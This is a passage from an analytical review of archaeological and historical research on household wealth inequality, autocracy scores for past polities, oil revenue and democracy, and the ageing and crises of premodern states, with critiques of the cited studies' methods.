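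Now two families acquire oxen. Each ploughs 10 hectares, less carefully than before, and harvests 1 tonne per hectare. After feeding the animals and paying for extra help at harvest, each family keeps 8 tonnes. The Gini coefficient for income rises from 0 to 0.13, but the other 18 families are no worse off, because 44 hectares are still free.

A few generations later there are 36 families, and six of them have oxen. The six plough 60 hectares, which leaves the other 30 families with 1.33 hectares and 2 tonnes each, and the coefficient has risen to 0.28. An extra hectare is worth 1.5 tonnes to any of these 30 families, while an extra worker is worth little outside the harvest. People who once would not have worked for less than 3 tonnes a year will now accept anything above 2. The families with oxen can hire them cheaply, or lend them a team in return for part of the crop, as elite households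 did in Bronze Age Mesopotamia. The children of the ox-owning families then inherit the land and the oxen.

In this example, the first oxen account for less than half of the rise in inequality. The rest comes only when the land runs out, which could take many centuries in a thinly populated region.

Bogaard's team classified 1,176 sites with suitable houses, using plant and animal remains, traces of terraces and canals, texts and ethnographic accounts:

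| Region | Labour-limited sites | Average Gini | Land-limited sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 191 | 0.237 | 194 | 0.349 |
| Asia | 212 | 0.247 | 53 | 0.417 |
| South America | 35 | 0.239 | 19 | 0.488 |
| Oceania | 6 | 0.259 | 18 | 0.464 |
| Mesoamerica | 1 | 0.278 | 154 | 0.423 |
| North America | 276 | 0.231 | 2 | 0.376 |
| Africa | 13 | 0.261 | 2 | 0.543 |
| World | 734 | 0.239 | 442 | 0.394 |

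The difference is in the same direction in every region. The last three regions add little evidence, because each has only one or two sites of one type. In Europe, Asia and South America, the difference is large and based on many more sites. A smaller set of sites with measured storage space shows the same pattern.

The comparison over time is even more persuasive. In both hemispheres, inequality in labour-limited settlements stayed at about 0.25 no matter how long ago farming had begun. The average for all settlements rose after farming began because more of them became land-limited.

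It is harder to establish that scarce land came before inequality. Where there were no plough animals, the specialists inferred land scarcity mainly from large terraces, canals and drained fields. Powerful people can order others to build these, so inequality may sometimes have produced the land-limited economy. Bogaard and colleagues accept that the two could have developed together, citing the Inca and Chimú states in the Andes, which took over and extended farmed landscapes by force. The Incas also moved whole groups of people to work on them.

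Some large cities had fairly equal houses even though land was scarce. Teotihuacan and Tlaxcallan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley and Athens all had coefficients below 0.40. Archaeologists associate all four with collective government, in which many people shared in decisions, and Bogaard's team thinks this limited inequality. Across the database, however, the form of government had no consistent effect on the gap between the two types of economy. Collective government seems to have narrowed the gap in western and southern Asia, Europe and South America, but not in Mesoamerica or North America.

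Town planning may explain some of the other low figures. At Olynthus in Greece, which had a coefficient of only 0.18, builders laid out part of the town on a regular grid. Plots of equal size would keep houses similar even if their owners had very different amounts of farmland.

### Ploughs, horses and metals

In 2017 Kohler and others published an earlier comparison in *Nature*, based on far fewer sites. They found that after farming began, inequality was greater in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica, and suggested that large domestic animals were the reason. Oxen let some Eurasian households farm much more land, and elites rode horses. People in the Americas had neither animal before Europeans arrived.

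The 2025 data support only part of this. Land-limited settlements in Mesoamerica were about as unequal as those in Asia and more unequal than those in Europe. South America had the highest average inequality of the well-sampled regions, even though its llamas carried loads but never pulled ploughs. Draught animals were therefore only one source of high inequality, and in the Americas there were others, such as terraces and irrigation.

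Land-limited economies seem to have lasted longer where there were plough animals. Bogaard's team found that inequality kept rising in the eastern hemisphere after farming began, while in the western hemisphere it rose and then fell as labour-limited economies reappeared in parts of the Andes and among the later Maya. Kohler's team, using the same database, describes inequality in the Americas as growing rapidly until the European conquest. The two accounts differ partly because Kohler's team analysed settlements of different rank separately, while Bogaard's team combined them. Inequality could have risen in the leading towns while small, equal settlements became a larger share of the sample.

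Kohler's team also used regressions to test the effects of individual technologies. In the table below, "strong" means the odds are at least about 19 to 1 that the effect has the stated direction, and "weak" means they are at least about 3 to 1. A dash means the team found no clear effect or could not test for one.

| Technology | World | Asia | Europe | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding | raises inequality (strong) | raises (strong) | – | – |
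| Pack animals | raises (weak) | – | – | raises (weak) |
| Plough animals | lowers (weak) | raises (weak) | raises (weak) | – |
| Copper smelting | lowers (weak) | lowers (strong) | – | lowers (weak) |
| Bronze smelting | lowers (weak) | – | – | – |
| Iron smelting | lowers (strong) | lowers (strong) | lowers (strong) | – |

The table's results for ploughing are all weak, and they conflict. When Kohler's team looked only at sites from the first 1,500 years after farming became common, plough animals went with more inequality, and that result was strong. But Kerig's team found that inequality fell slightly in most regions when people began to use animals for ploughing. The effect of the plough itself therefore seems to vary with time and place, and the comparison of land-limited and labour-limited economies is better evidence for the argument about oxen.

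The clearest result is for iron, which was associated with smaller wealth gaps between households. Kohler's team offers two explanations. Iron tools helped ordinary farmers produce more. Iron weapons were also cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm many more people, who could then bargain for a larger share. In the first 1,500 years after farming began, however, iron was associated with more inequality, perhaps because it was still too rare to reach most farmers.

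Iron and mounted warfare together predicted larger states in the Seshat regressions, but in the house data iron and riding have opposite associations with inequality. A state that acquired both could have grown much larger with little change in how evenly wealth was distributed among its households. But the house regressions are weaker evidence of cause than the Seshat results, because they compare sites without following them from century to century, and Kohler's team calls them exploratory.

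Defensive walls are another technology whose association with inequality changed over time. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025) compared fortified and unfortified settlements in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*. According to the summary in the project's introduction, fortified sites from before about 6,000 years ago were no more unequal than unfortified ones, and often slightly less so. Most of these early fortified sites had labour-limited economies. Later fortified sites, especially in western Asia, were more unequal than their unfortified neighbours. The researchers think that early walls protected the whole community, while later ones mainly protected property.

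### Growth and the ceiling on inequality

A poor society cannot be very unequal, because its poorest members would starve. If 100 households each need one unit of food and together produce 120, the Gini coefficient is only about 0.17 even when one household takes the entire surplus. If they produce 300 units and one household takes all 200 spare units, the coefficient is 0.66. The richer community might also share the surplus equally and have a coefficient of 0. Greater output raises the maximum possible inequality, but it does not determine how close a society comes to that maximum.

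Feinman, Cervantes Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, found this kind of pattern in the house data, using the size of societies instead of their output. The number of levels in a polity's hierarchy accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in inequality across all sites, and for 27 per cent among sites with at least 50 measured houses (42 per cent when the researchers also count how autocratic the government was). The link between population and inequality is similarly weak. The spread of inequality changes most. In polities with three or more levels, the most unequal settlements are much more unequal than any in simpler polities, but fairly equal ones remain common. Eight capitals of polities with three or more levels had coefficients above 0.75, including Babylon, Assur, Knossos and Chan Chan in Peru.

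A claim about potential is hard to disprove, since both high and low inequality are consistent with it. The growing spread is firmer evidence, because large polities would cluster around a high value if size alone produced inequality. The timing also counts against size as the sole cause. In both south-west Asia and Mesoamerica, the largest rise in inequality came after the first cities, by several centuries in Mesoamerica.

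Feinman and colleagues note that the highest coefficients come mostly from south-west Asia, Europe and South America, which had both herd animals and metals. A few people can accumulate and control these without depending on many workers. In Mesoamerica, metals appeared after about 600 CE, when inequality also rose in some of the main towns. This need not conflict with the finding that smelting lowered inequality, because Feinman's team looked at where the extreme cases occurred, while Kohler's estimated the average effect after allowing for rank, riding and land. Gold and bronze may have helped a few rulers become very rich in some places, while iron tools helped ordinary farmers in many more.

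Ortman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about growth using a different method. A settlement's population accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in inequality, and average house size, which they use to measure productivity, accounts for 13 per cent. When they followed regions from one period to the next, growth in average house size was unrelated to growth in inequality. In Archaic Greece and among the Late Preclassic Maya, houses became both larger and more equal in size.

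### Inequality and how long settlements lasted

Lawrence and colleagues found a weak tendency for settlements that lasted longer than their regional average to be slightly more unequal, the opposite of what we would expect if inequality made communities unstable. They compared settlements with their regional averages because those averages range from 14 years to more than 2,000. The link was stronger in larger settlement systems, but among settlements at the bottom of a hierarchy, those that lasted longer tended to be less unequal.

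The overall link is fragile. After the researchers allowed for settlement rank, population and the time since farming began, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06). When they analysed the five large regions separately, the link was not significant in any of them, and in South America it was slightly negative.

Lawrence's team suggests that large towns could draw food and goods from the surrounding villages, which would help the towns through bad years and also make some residents rich. The team does not think that inequality itself helped settlements survive, because settlements that had already existed for a long time were not more unequal than others, and unequal ones did not last longer afterward. Most sites have houses from only one period, so the team had to assume that inequality in that period was typical of the settlement's whole life. The results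 are also about towns and villages, many of which outlived the states that ruled them.

### From wealth to political power

Good evidence shows that wealth gaps widened some time after farming began, and that scarce, inheritable property was important in widening them. Kohler's team also argues that richer households often went on to control their neighbours. In their account, once all the good land had owners, a poor family could no longer leave a demanding patron and start a farm elsewhere. Disputes over land also became more common, and the better-off households who settled them gained influence. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what they know of such societies and did not test it.

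Leaders could also gain power by means other than wealth. Kohler and colleagues cite the archaeologist Timothy Pauketat in their introduction to the studies. He argues that power in parts of eastern North America depended more on uniting followers with different beliefs than on wealth. Kohler and colleagues deliberately measured economic differences separately from political ones so that later research could examine how the two are related.

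The project scores how far each polity concentrated power, but architecture is one of the score's three components. A large palace can therefore raise both the autocracy score and the Gini coefficient, which makes the two look more closely connected than they were. Even so, the two did not always match. The project's specialists classed Tenochtitlan as collectively governed, although its houses were among the most unequal in the data. The towns of Silchester, Cirencester and Wroxeter in Roman Britain all had coefficients below 0.40, but their residents lived under an emperor they could neither choose nor remove.

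## Autocracy scores for forty past cases

Floor plans are poor evidence of whether anyone could overrule a ruler. The most direct measure of concentrated power in this literature is the autocracy index that Feinman and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The team, mostly archaeologists but including Stasavage, scored 31 polities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, four of them at more than one date, for a total of 40 cases.

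### How the index works

The index adds up six scores, each between 0 and 1, so it runs from 0 to 6, with higher totals for more autocratic governments. Four of the scores concern the concentration of power: who made important decisions, where they made them, whether institutions could check the ruler, and how the government presented itself in art and inscriptions. The other two concern inclusion, or whether ordinary people could meet and talk and whether they could find out what their government was doing.

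The team measured these topics with 27 proxies, which are features that leave traces in ruins or texts. For most proxies, coders answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a wall closed off the centre of the capital. An autocratic answer scores 1, a collective answer scores 0, and a few proxies allow 0.5 for something in between. A topic's score is the average of its proxy scores. If coders could not answer a question, they entered "no data" and that proxy was left out of the average, so a feature was not assumed absent just because evidence was missing.

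The Athenian council met in a public building called the bouleuterion, whereas the rulers of Tikal, a Maya city in present-day Guatemala, had several throne rooms in a palace complex. In a Knowable Magazine interview, *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Feinman adds that the tops of Tikal's temples have room for only one to three people, while at least ten or twelve could meet on the pyramids of Teotihuacan in Mexico. The table below illustrates the study's rules by applying them to well-known features of Athens and Tikal, but the coding is not the team's own.

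| Proxy | Athens | Tikal |
|---|---|---|
| Where leaders made decisions | Council house: 0 | Palace: 1 |
| Room in public buildings | Enough for large groups: 0 | Enough for a few people: 1 |
| Monuments to individual rulers | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| An identifiable ruler | No, citizens filled most offices by lot: 0 | Yes, a king: 1 |
| Inherited rule | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| Meeting space per inhabitant of the polity | Under 1 square metre: 1 | Under 1 square metre: 1 |

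The last four rows belong to the topic of who made decisions, and they average 0.25 for Athens and 1 for Tikal. These averages leave out the topic's fifth proxy, whether religion and government had separate hierarchies.

Athens scores 1 for meeting space only because of its size. A polity needs at least one square metre of meeting space per inhabitant to score 0, so a state of 100,000 people would need ten hectares of council chambers. Almost any large state will fail this test. Another proxy divides the area of the largest public square by the population of the capital, which also makes polities with big capitals look more autocratic. Both proxies therefore bias the index towards higher autocracy scores for large polities. If the team found only a weak link between population and autocracy despite this bias, the true link may be even weaker.

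Averaging also gives some proxies more influence than others. Art and inscriptions have three proxies, so one answer about public art can change the index by a third of a point. An answer about where leaders made decisions can change it by only a sixth, because that topic has six proxies. But four of those six depend on the palace, so a city with a huge palace will score high on all four.

A more serious gap is that none of the eight proxies for inclusion records what share of adults could take part in politics. Athens barred women, slaves and resident foreigners from its assembly. Together they made up most of the adult population, but the index does not directly count their exclusion against Athens. Feinman defends the method by arguing that, with so many proxies, a dispute about one will hardly affect the results. That is reasonable for isolated mistakes, but not for something that all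 the proxies leave out.

### What went with autocracy

Feinman and colleagues compared the index with one other feature at a time:

| Feature | R-squared | P value | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rituals built on spectacle and the ruler | 0.585 | below 0.000001 | 39 |
| External financing | 0.537 | below 0.000001 | 40 |
| Officials chosen for loyalty or kinship, not merit | 0.533 | below 0.00001 | 31 |
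| Inequality in house size (Gini coefficient) | 0.392 | 0.003 | 20 |
| Inequality in burials and valued goods | 0.367 | below 0.0001 | 40 |
| Levels in the political hierarchy | 0.166 | 0.015 | 35 |
| Population | 0.112 | 0.034 | 40 |
| Time since farming began | 0.047 | 0.18 | 39 |

Population has a weak but statistically significant link with autocracy, so the study's press release, Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026), goes too far in saying that population "did not account for" autocracy. The time since farming began has no significant link with autocracy. None of the three continents had consistently more autocratic governments than the others, and polities in Mesoamerica alone ranged from highly collective to highly autocratic.

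In the press release, Feinman calls financing the strongest factor, although ritual has a slightly higher R-squared. A good reason to give ritual less weight is that two of its three proxies, whether the ruler was the central figure in public rituals and whether he claimed to be a god, come close to describing an autocrat. Jacob Holland-Lulewicz, a co-author, similarly says in Penn State's *Q&A* that spectacle and hand-picked officials are part of how autocrats rule but do not necessarily drive autocracy.

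The result for officials seems to conflict with Stasavage's earlier argument that a strong bureaucracy let rulers do without councils. The kind of bureaucracy may explain the difference. Feinman argues that Chinese officials, who had to pass an examination and kept loyalties to their home towns, often checked the emperor. They could do so even without a council that had the right to refuse him.

The team scored external financing with four questions: whether the polity had royal estates, whether slaves or other coerced workers supported the government, whether rulers controlled mines, and whether they controlled long-distance trade routes. The team's definition also includes war booty, but the team did not score it separately. Income from broad taxes was a weaker predictor of autocracy by itself, because every government in the sample raised some of its income that way. Subtracting the tax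 score from the external financing score gave an R-squared with autocracy of 0.437.

### Why rulers bargain over taxes

The explanation goes back to the political scientist Margaret Levi. According to a blog post on this research, *Why haven't you read Blanton & Fargher (2008)?* (2014), she argued that a state's revenue depends on how much bargaining power rulers and subjects have, what it costs to make and enforce agreements, and how long rulers expect to stay in office. A ruler who needs taxes from many people has to win some cooperation from them, and they can ask for something in return.

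In a hypothetical example, a ruler can collect 1,000 units of tax a year if people cooperate. If they hide their harvests, he has to pay searchers and is left with 600. People will cooperate if he accepts a council, which will insist on spending a fifth of his revenue on roads and wells. He accepts because he would still keep 800.

Then he acquires a silver mine worth 1,500 a year. Without the council he has 1,500 + 600 = 2,100. With the council he keeps four-fifths of 2,500, which is 2,000. He is now better off without the council, as he would be whenever the mine brings in more than 1,000 a year.

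This result depends on the council having a say over both the silver and the taxes. If the council could spend a fifth of the taxes but none of the silver, the ruler would gain 200 by keeping the council, however rich the mine was. Outside income therefore discourages power-sharing when the people who share power would also claim part of that income, or when the ruler can use it to pay for force.

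Feinman stresses the use of force. A ruler with a mine or a trade route can pay a few people to protect it and largely ignore everyone else. The 2014 blog post similarly reports that the most despotic rulers taxed lightly and mostly left their subjects alone, while more collective states had higher taxes, more officials and closer surveillance.

### Thirty earlier cases

In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, Blanton and Fargher (2009) tested Levi's theory on 30 states, ten of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They classed each state's revenue as mainly external, mainly internal (from broad taxes) or mixed. They then scored its public goods, its bureaucracy and the control over its rulers. The last score includes whether people could judge and remove a ruler, whether they could observe how he made decisions, and whether he lived much more lavishly than they did.

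Among the Lozi of present-day Zambia, for example, the king's chief councillor was always a commoner, and the job included rebuking the king in private. The Lozi score 15 for control over rulers on a scale from 6 to 18, compared with 18 for Athens.

Reliance on broad taxes had a correlation of 0.79 with public goods, 0.61 with bureaucracy and 0.44 with control over rulers. The corresponding R-squared values are about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.19. The value for control over rulers is the most relevant to concentrated power, and it is much lower than the 0.54 in the 2026 study. Taxpayers seem to have obtained public goods, such as roads and water supplies, more often than control over their rulers.

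In the published scores, only one of the 14 states with mainly external revenue, the Swahili trading town of Lamu, reached the midpoint of 12 for control over its rulers. Seven of the 16 states with internal or mixed revenue did. Tibet relied on taxes but had one of the two lowest scores. The proportions are rough because there are so few cases, but they suggest that rulers with their own income were seldom under much control, and that dependence on taxes allowed such control but did not guarantee it.

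One of those seven, the Roman Empire between 69 and 192 CE, is doubtful. Blanton and Fargher class it as tax-financed and give it exactly 12 for control over its rulers. Its three scores add up to 48, close to Athens's 52, partly because its public goods score is the highest in the sample. That total is hard to reconcile with the 2026 study's account of emperors who replaced elected officials with loyal aristocrats. A state can provide excellent roads without letting anyone remove its ruler, so the combined score is a poor measure of concentrated power.

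The evidence was weaker for another part of the bargaining theory, which says that taxpayers should have more leverage if they can move away. Feinman relies on this idea when he explains why broad taxation favours collective government. Blanton and Fargher spent considerable time coding how easily people could leave each state, but the results were mixed and hard to interpret, and the main analysis omits them.

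Karaman and Pamuk (2013) add a further qualification from European tax records. Under pressure from war, representative governments were better at building up the state in urban, commercial economies, but authoritarian governments were better at it in rural, agrarian ones. Perhaps merchants had more leverage than peasants because they could hide or move their wealth, which was not tied up in land. If so, taxpayers' bargaining power depends on what they own as well as on how many of them a ruler needs.

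### Oil and democracy

Oil provides a modern test with much better dates. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked after 1960 and then fell for at least a decade. It measures democracy with an index covering fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association.

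Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. The count by itself is weak evidence, because democracy spread in much of the world during part of this period. The researchers therefore estimated an equation of this form:

democracy score = country's usual level + worldwide effect of the year + effect of years before or after the peak

The "worldwide" term is the average for the oil producers in the sample, so the equation compares each country with its own past and with other producers in the same year. Countries approaching the peak followed the same trend as the other producers. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend.

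Most of the effect came from countries that peaked after 1980, whose scores rose by about 13 points. In countries that peaked earlier, the rise was about 8 points and not statistically significant. This timing fits the theory, because foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until the 1970s, when most exporting governments nationalised the industry and began to collect that income themselves. The larger producers also seem to have changed more than the smaller ones, though only six countries are in that group and the difference could be due to chance.

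Andersen and colleagues also found that government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national income over ten years. Protests for democracy increased soon after the peak, and elections became more competitive, but state violence declined only about a decade later. These findings fit the idea that oil money keeps autocrats in power, but they are weaker evidence that taxation gives people a voice. Since total revenue fell, governments evidently did not make up for the lost oil money with taxes. Some rulers may have weakened simply because they could no longer pay their soldiers or keep prices low.

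The gains were also limited. Oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries even after the peak. Those that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak the gap mainly stopped growing.

Other researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, an effect known as the oil curse. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries with "synthetic" versions of themselves, weighted mixtures of other countries chosen to match them before the discovery. They found that the effect differed from country to country, and they list three earlier studies that contradict the oil curse. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, and its evidence for a curse depends on which other factors the analysis controls for.

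Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, conclude that researchers still disagree about whether a curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian governments. This narrower claim is easier to reconcile with the conflicting results, because oil may help an autocrat survive without turning an established democracy into an autocracy. Denmark, one of the 36 producers in the 2022 study, has the highest democracy score in the sample.

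### Who chose and coded the cases

Feinman and colleagues chose forty polities that members of the team knew well, so the cases are not a random sample of past governments. None of them is in Africa. The older set of 30 states partly fills that gap, but it does not use the same index.

The number of independent cases is also smaller than 40. Rome accounts for seven of the 40, and Angkor in Cambodia and two Mesoamerican sites account for two each. Several of the others are Maya cities that shared art, rituals and ideas about kingship. If we count each repeated site once, which leaves 31 cases, and keep the correlations the same, the P value for population rises from 0.034 to about 0.07 and is no longer significant. The P value for external financing stays below 0.00001, so duplication doesn't undermine the main result. Problems with how the team coded the cases still might.

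The same specialist usually scored both a polity's government and its sources of income. Teotihuacan left no written records of its finances, and Feinman infers that it relied on labour taxes partly because there is no sign that its government directed long-distance trade. An expert who already thinks of a city as collectively governed may be readier to make that inference. Two members of the team reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the whole group discussed them at a workshop. This helps to align the experts' standards but does not show whether someone without their expectations would give the same scores. Blanton and Fargher had a better safeguard, since both independently coded about 80 per cent of their cases before comparing results.

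The team also revised its proxies during coding. It coded 12 cases, found the results promising, then added more cases and kept refining the protocol. Some revision is unavoidable when the same questions have to work for both Rome and the Zuni of North America. But the researchers already expected financing to matter, and revisions made after seeing early results can favour the expected answer.

Some of the measures overlap by definition. A polity without a monarch can hardly have royal estates, so one of the four questions about external financing partly measures whether there was a monarch. Palaces also make the link with inequality harder to interpret, as they do in the house-size project. Consistent with this, the Gini coefficient has an R-squared of 0.518 with concentration of power, which includes the palace proxies, but only 0.049 with inclusion, which does not. The broader measure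 of inequality is less affected, with values of 0.371 and 0.224, though it includes a question about rulers' graves.

Each published regression uses a single predictor, so none tests whether financing still matters after controlling for population, region and shared culture. The regressions also compare conditions at the same date, so they can't show whether financing affected autocracy or autocracy affected financing. Feinman thinks outside income and autocracy reinforced each other. He describes how rulers who captured workers for their estates could turn ordinary farming, which had required the cooperation of free farmers, into a source of income they controlled themselves.

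### Autocracy rose and fell

The same place could be governed differently at different times. Feinman and colleagues report different scores at different dates for Rome, Angkor and the Mesoamerican towns of Chiapa de Corzo and Altar de Sacrificios. Rome moved away from autocracy and later back toward it. By tradition, the Romans expelled their last king in 509 BCE and set up a republic, and almost five centuries later Augustus became the first emperor. Keith Kintigh, another co-author, says in ASU News' *Deep history of democracy* (2026) that governments did not always change "in an autocratic direction".

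The end of the Roman Republic also gives some evidence about the order of events, which the regressions lack. Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul made him very rich, and that wealth helped him challenge the Republic's institutions. Here the outside income came before the loss of shared power. However, Caesar also had a loyal army, and a single case cannot separate the effects of money and soldiers.

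Collective government lasted more than a thousand years at Monte Albán, in southern Mexico. Statues glorifying rulers then appeared, along with evidence that those rulers had inherited their position, and the city later collapsed. Feinman concludes that democracies are particularly fragile, but Monte Albán is a poor example of this because its collective government lasted so long.

### What this implies for technology

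Farming is the only technology the study tests. *Vicious Cycles* (Independent Media Institute, 2026), an article by one of the study's authors, places "technological development" among the weaker predictors of autocracy, but the published analysis does not test weapons, metals or writing.

The findings on revenue suggest that a technology may help to concentrate power if it gives rulers income they can collect without the cooperation of most of their people, although the researchers did not test this. Pumps that let a king dig deeper silver mines would be an example. A better plough used by thousands of independent farmers could have the opposite effect, because the ruler would have to tax those farmers to benefit from it.

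On this view, the same technology can have different effects depending on who controls the proceeds. The political effect of oil became clearer after governments took over the industry, a century after drilling began. Athens had rich silver mines and many slaves, yet it has the highest possible score for control over its rulers. Its citizens already had an assembly and courts that could decide how to use the silver.

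Rulers also need more from other people than revenue. A king who owned a silver mine could do without most taxpayers, but he still depended on miners, guards and soldiers. The autocracy index does not measure how easily they could refuse to obey him.

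## How often states collapsed and what followed

A government may fall when soldiers, taxpayers or rival nobles refuse to obey its ruler. Estimates of how often this happened vary widely, mainly because researchers count different events.

So far, collapse has meant a breakdown of central government. State termination is a broader category that includes any case in which a state stops existing as a separate unit, even if a neighbour annexes it intact. Some datasets also count a new dynasty as a new state. A political crisis is a period of high risk that the government may or may not survive. *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) lists reform, entrenchment, breakdown and collapse as possible outcomes of a crisis.

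Three entries in Seshat's crisis records show how much the choice matters:

| Case | Crisis | Termination | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenicia, 1200–1150 BCE: its cities came through a regional catastrophe | yes | no | no |
| Western Han China, 11 BCE–9 CE: a regent took the throne | yes | yes | no |
| Monte Albán, 900–1000 CE: the state split into 15 to 20 small polities | yes | yes | yes |

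A study of state terminations would count these two cases as the same kind of event. The Han regent, Wang Mang, had one emperor poisoned and replaced him with an infant. Coders recorded uprisings but no civil war or loss of territory, so power changed hands while the state stayed whole. In the valley around Monte Albán, power was divided among many rulers, and the population grew to its highest level yet.

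### Do states become more fragile with age?

Survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, estimates the risk that something ends within a period, given that it has lasted until the start of that period. Take 100 invented states:

| Age in years | States at the start | States that ended | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 100–200 | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| 200–300 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
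| 300–400 | 24 | 12 | 50% |

Fewer states ended in their fourth century than in their second, but only because fewer were left. A surviving state's risk of ending rose with age and then levelled off. The method can also include states that still existed when the records stop. If the records stop in 1800, a state that formed in 1700 and still existed then counts as having survived its first century, and then drops out of the calculation.

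In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied this method to premodern states. According to an article on the website Resilience, they built a database called MOROS, which covers 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and got similar results from 291 Seshat polities. The risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then stabilised, which allowed some states to last for millennia. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years.

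Scheffer's team thinks that states gradually lose resilience, so that a drought or invasion they would once have survived destroys them. Kohler, a co-author who also led the house-size research, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that external shocks are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they cause collapse. The suggested causes of ageing include environmental damage and growing inequality. A curve of risk against age does not show which is responsible, because any harmful process that takes about two centuries would produce the same shape.

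Gaps in the record could account for part of the rise in risk. Short-lived states leave few traces, and some fall between Seshat's century marks. If another 30 of the invented states had ended in their first century without leaving a record, the true risk in that century would be 50 out of 130, or 38 per cent, almost the same as in the next. The levelling off is ambiguous too, because if the weakest states fall early, the survivors are sturdier on average, which can hide any further effect of ageing.

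In an earlier study, *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when the risk of ending stays the same as an empire ages. If empires last 220 years on average, a constant risk means that about 37 per cent of them end in any given century, however old they are. Forty-one cases are too few to reveal a moderate change in risk, and a list of empires leaves out states that fell before they grew large. Scheffer's larger samples are therefore better evidence, although the two databases probably cover many of the same states and have some of the same gaps.

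### What happened in 168 crises

The Seshat team's Crisis Database (CrisisDB) records what happened during periods of turmoil, whether or not the state survived. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) analyses 168 cases from prehistory to the industrial age. Each entry has 15 fields for harmful or violent outcomes, such as civil war, epidemics and the murder of a ruler. Another six cover changes to the constitution, labour, unfree labour, voting rights, public goods and religion.

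Published frequencies have changed as the database has grown. Salon (2023) reported an early count by Turchin, who had about 300 cases but good data on only about 100. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) gives more percentages that seem to come from the same count, since the figures in both articles match. Daniel Hoyer, who leads much of this research, gave newer figures for almost 200 cases in an article for general readers, *History's crisis detectives* (2024).

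| Outcome | Early count | Hoyer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution or civil war | about 75% | – |
| Civil war or major uprising | – | over half |
| Many elites lost their status | nearly two-thirds | – |
| Population fell | about half | – |
| Ruler assassinated | 40% | about 35% |
| Major epidemic | 30% | – |
| Elites targeted for extermination | about 17% | – |
| Lost territory or collapsed completely | – | almost 40% |

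The share of crises with large-scale internal violence seems to have fallen, although the two categories differ slightly. One possible reason is that researchers start with famous upheavals and add milder ones later. The database's "collapse" field records population collapse and is present in only about 5 per cent of cases. Reading it as state collapse would wrongly suggest that states hardly ever fell apart.

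Unknown values cause the same problem here as in the retracted study of moralizing gods. In the first nine records of Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, coders marked the assassination of a ruler as present once, absent twice and unknown six times. The assassination rate is 11 per cent if we count the unknowns as absent and 33 per cent if we drop them. Seven of the nine records are from the Americas before European contact, where written evidence is scarce, so the remaining records may be more complete. The team measures a crisis's severity by adding up its outcomes, which makes poorly documented crises look mild.

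The main finding is that the outcomes were uncorrelated. A civil war during a crisis, for example, does little to predict whether the population fell or the state broke up. In a preprint of the study, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) also found that a polity's territory, religion, administrative size and date did little to predict the outcomes. Reforms followed 65 per cent of crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the others, while the severity of the crisis made no difference.

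These percentages describe what happened once a crisis had begun, in a sample of crises that historians had already noticed. They do not give the chance that an ordinary state would collapse in a given century, or show how often power became more concentrated. The fields can record that a ruler fell, but not whether his successor faced fewer checks. Another part of the Seshat database may be more useful for studying the concentration of power. It lists about 3,450 transfers of power in 261 polities and marks those that involved a military revolt, a popular uprising or a conflict within the elite.

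### Wages, elites and state revenue

Structural-demographic theory is an attempt to explain why crises begin. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it to explain why states broke down in early modern England, France, Turkey and China, and Turchin later turned it into a mathematical model. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A period of growth ends while the population keeps rising, so wages fall. Employers and landowners profit from cheap labour, and the number of rich families grows faster than the number of high offices, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Those who miss out on office compete more fiercely, the rich protect themselves from taxes, and the state runs short of money just when it needs to respond. After that, a riot or a bad harvest can start a major conflict.

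Hoyer cites the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China as an example of elite overproduction. Its leaders included educated men who had spent years preparing for the civil service examinations and found no posts.

Technology could affect each of these pressures. Machines that replace workers can lower wages in the same way that population growth does. New industries create rich families who want political influence, but those industries also give the state something new to tax. Turchin's Political Stress Indicator multiplies the pressures together, so a change in one can offset a change in another.

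Suppose popular distress, elite competition and fiscal distress each start at 1, and total stress is the three multiplied together. A new loom cuts wages by a sixth, which raises popular distress to 1.2. The owners' profits increase the number of families seeking office by half, so elite competition rises to 1.5. If the owners pay no extra tax and fiscal distress stays at 1, total stress is 1.2 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.8. If the state taxes the profits and fiscal distress falls to 0.6, the total is 1.08. In this invented case, the same loom nearly doubles the stress or hardly changes it, depending on whether the state receives a share of the gains. The crisis database does not record new technologies, so it cannot show whether real cases worked this way.

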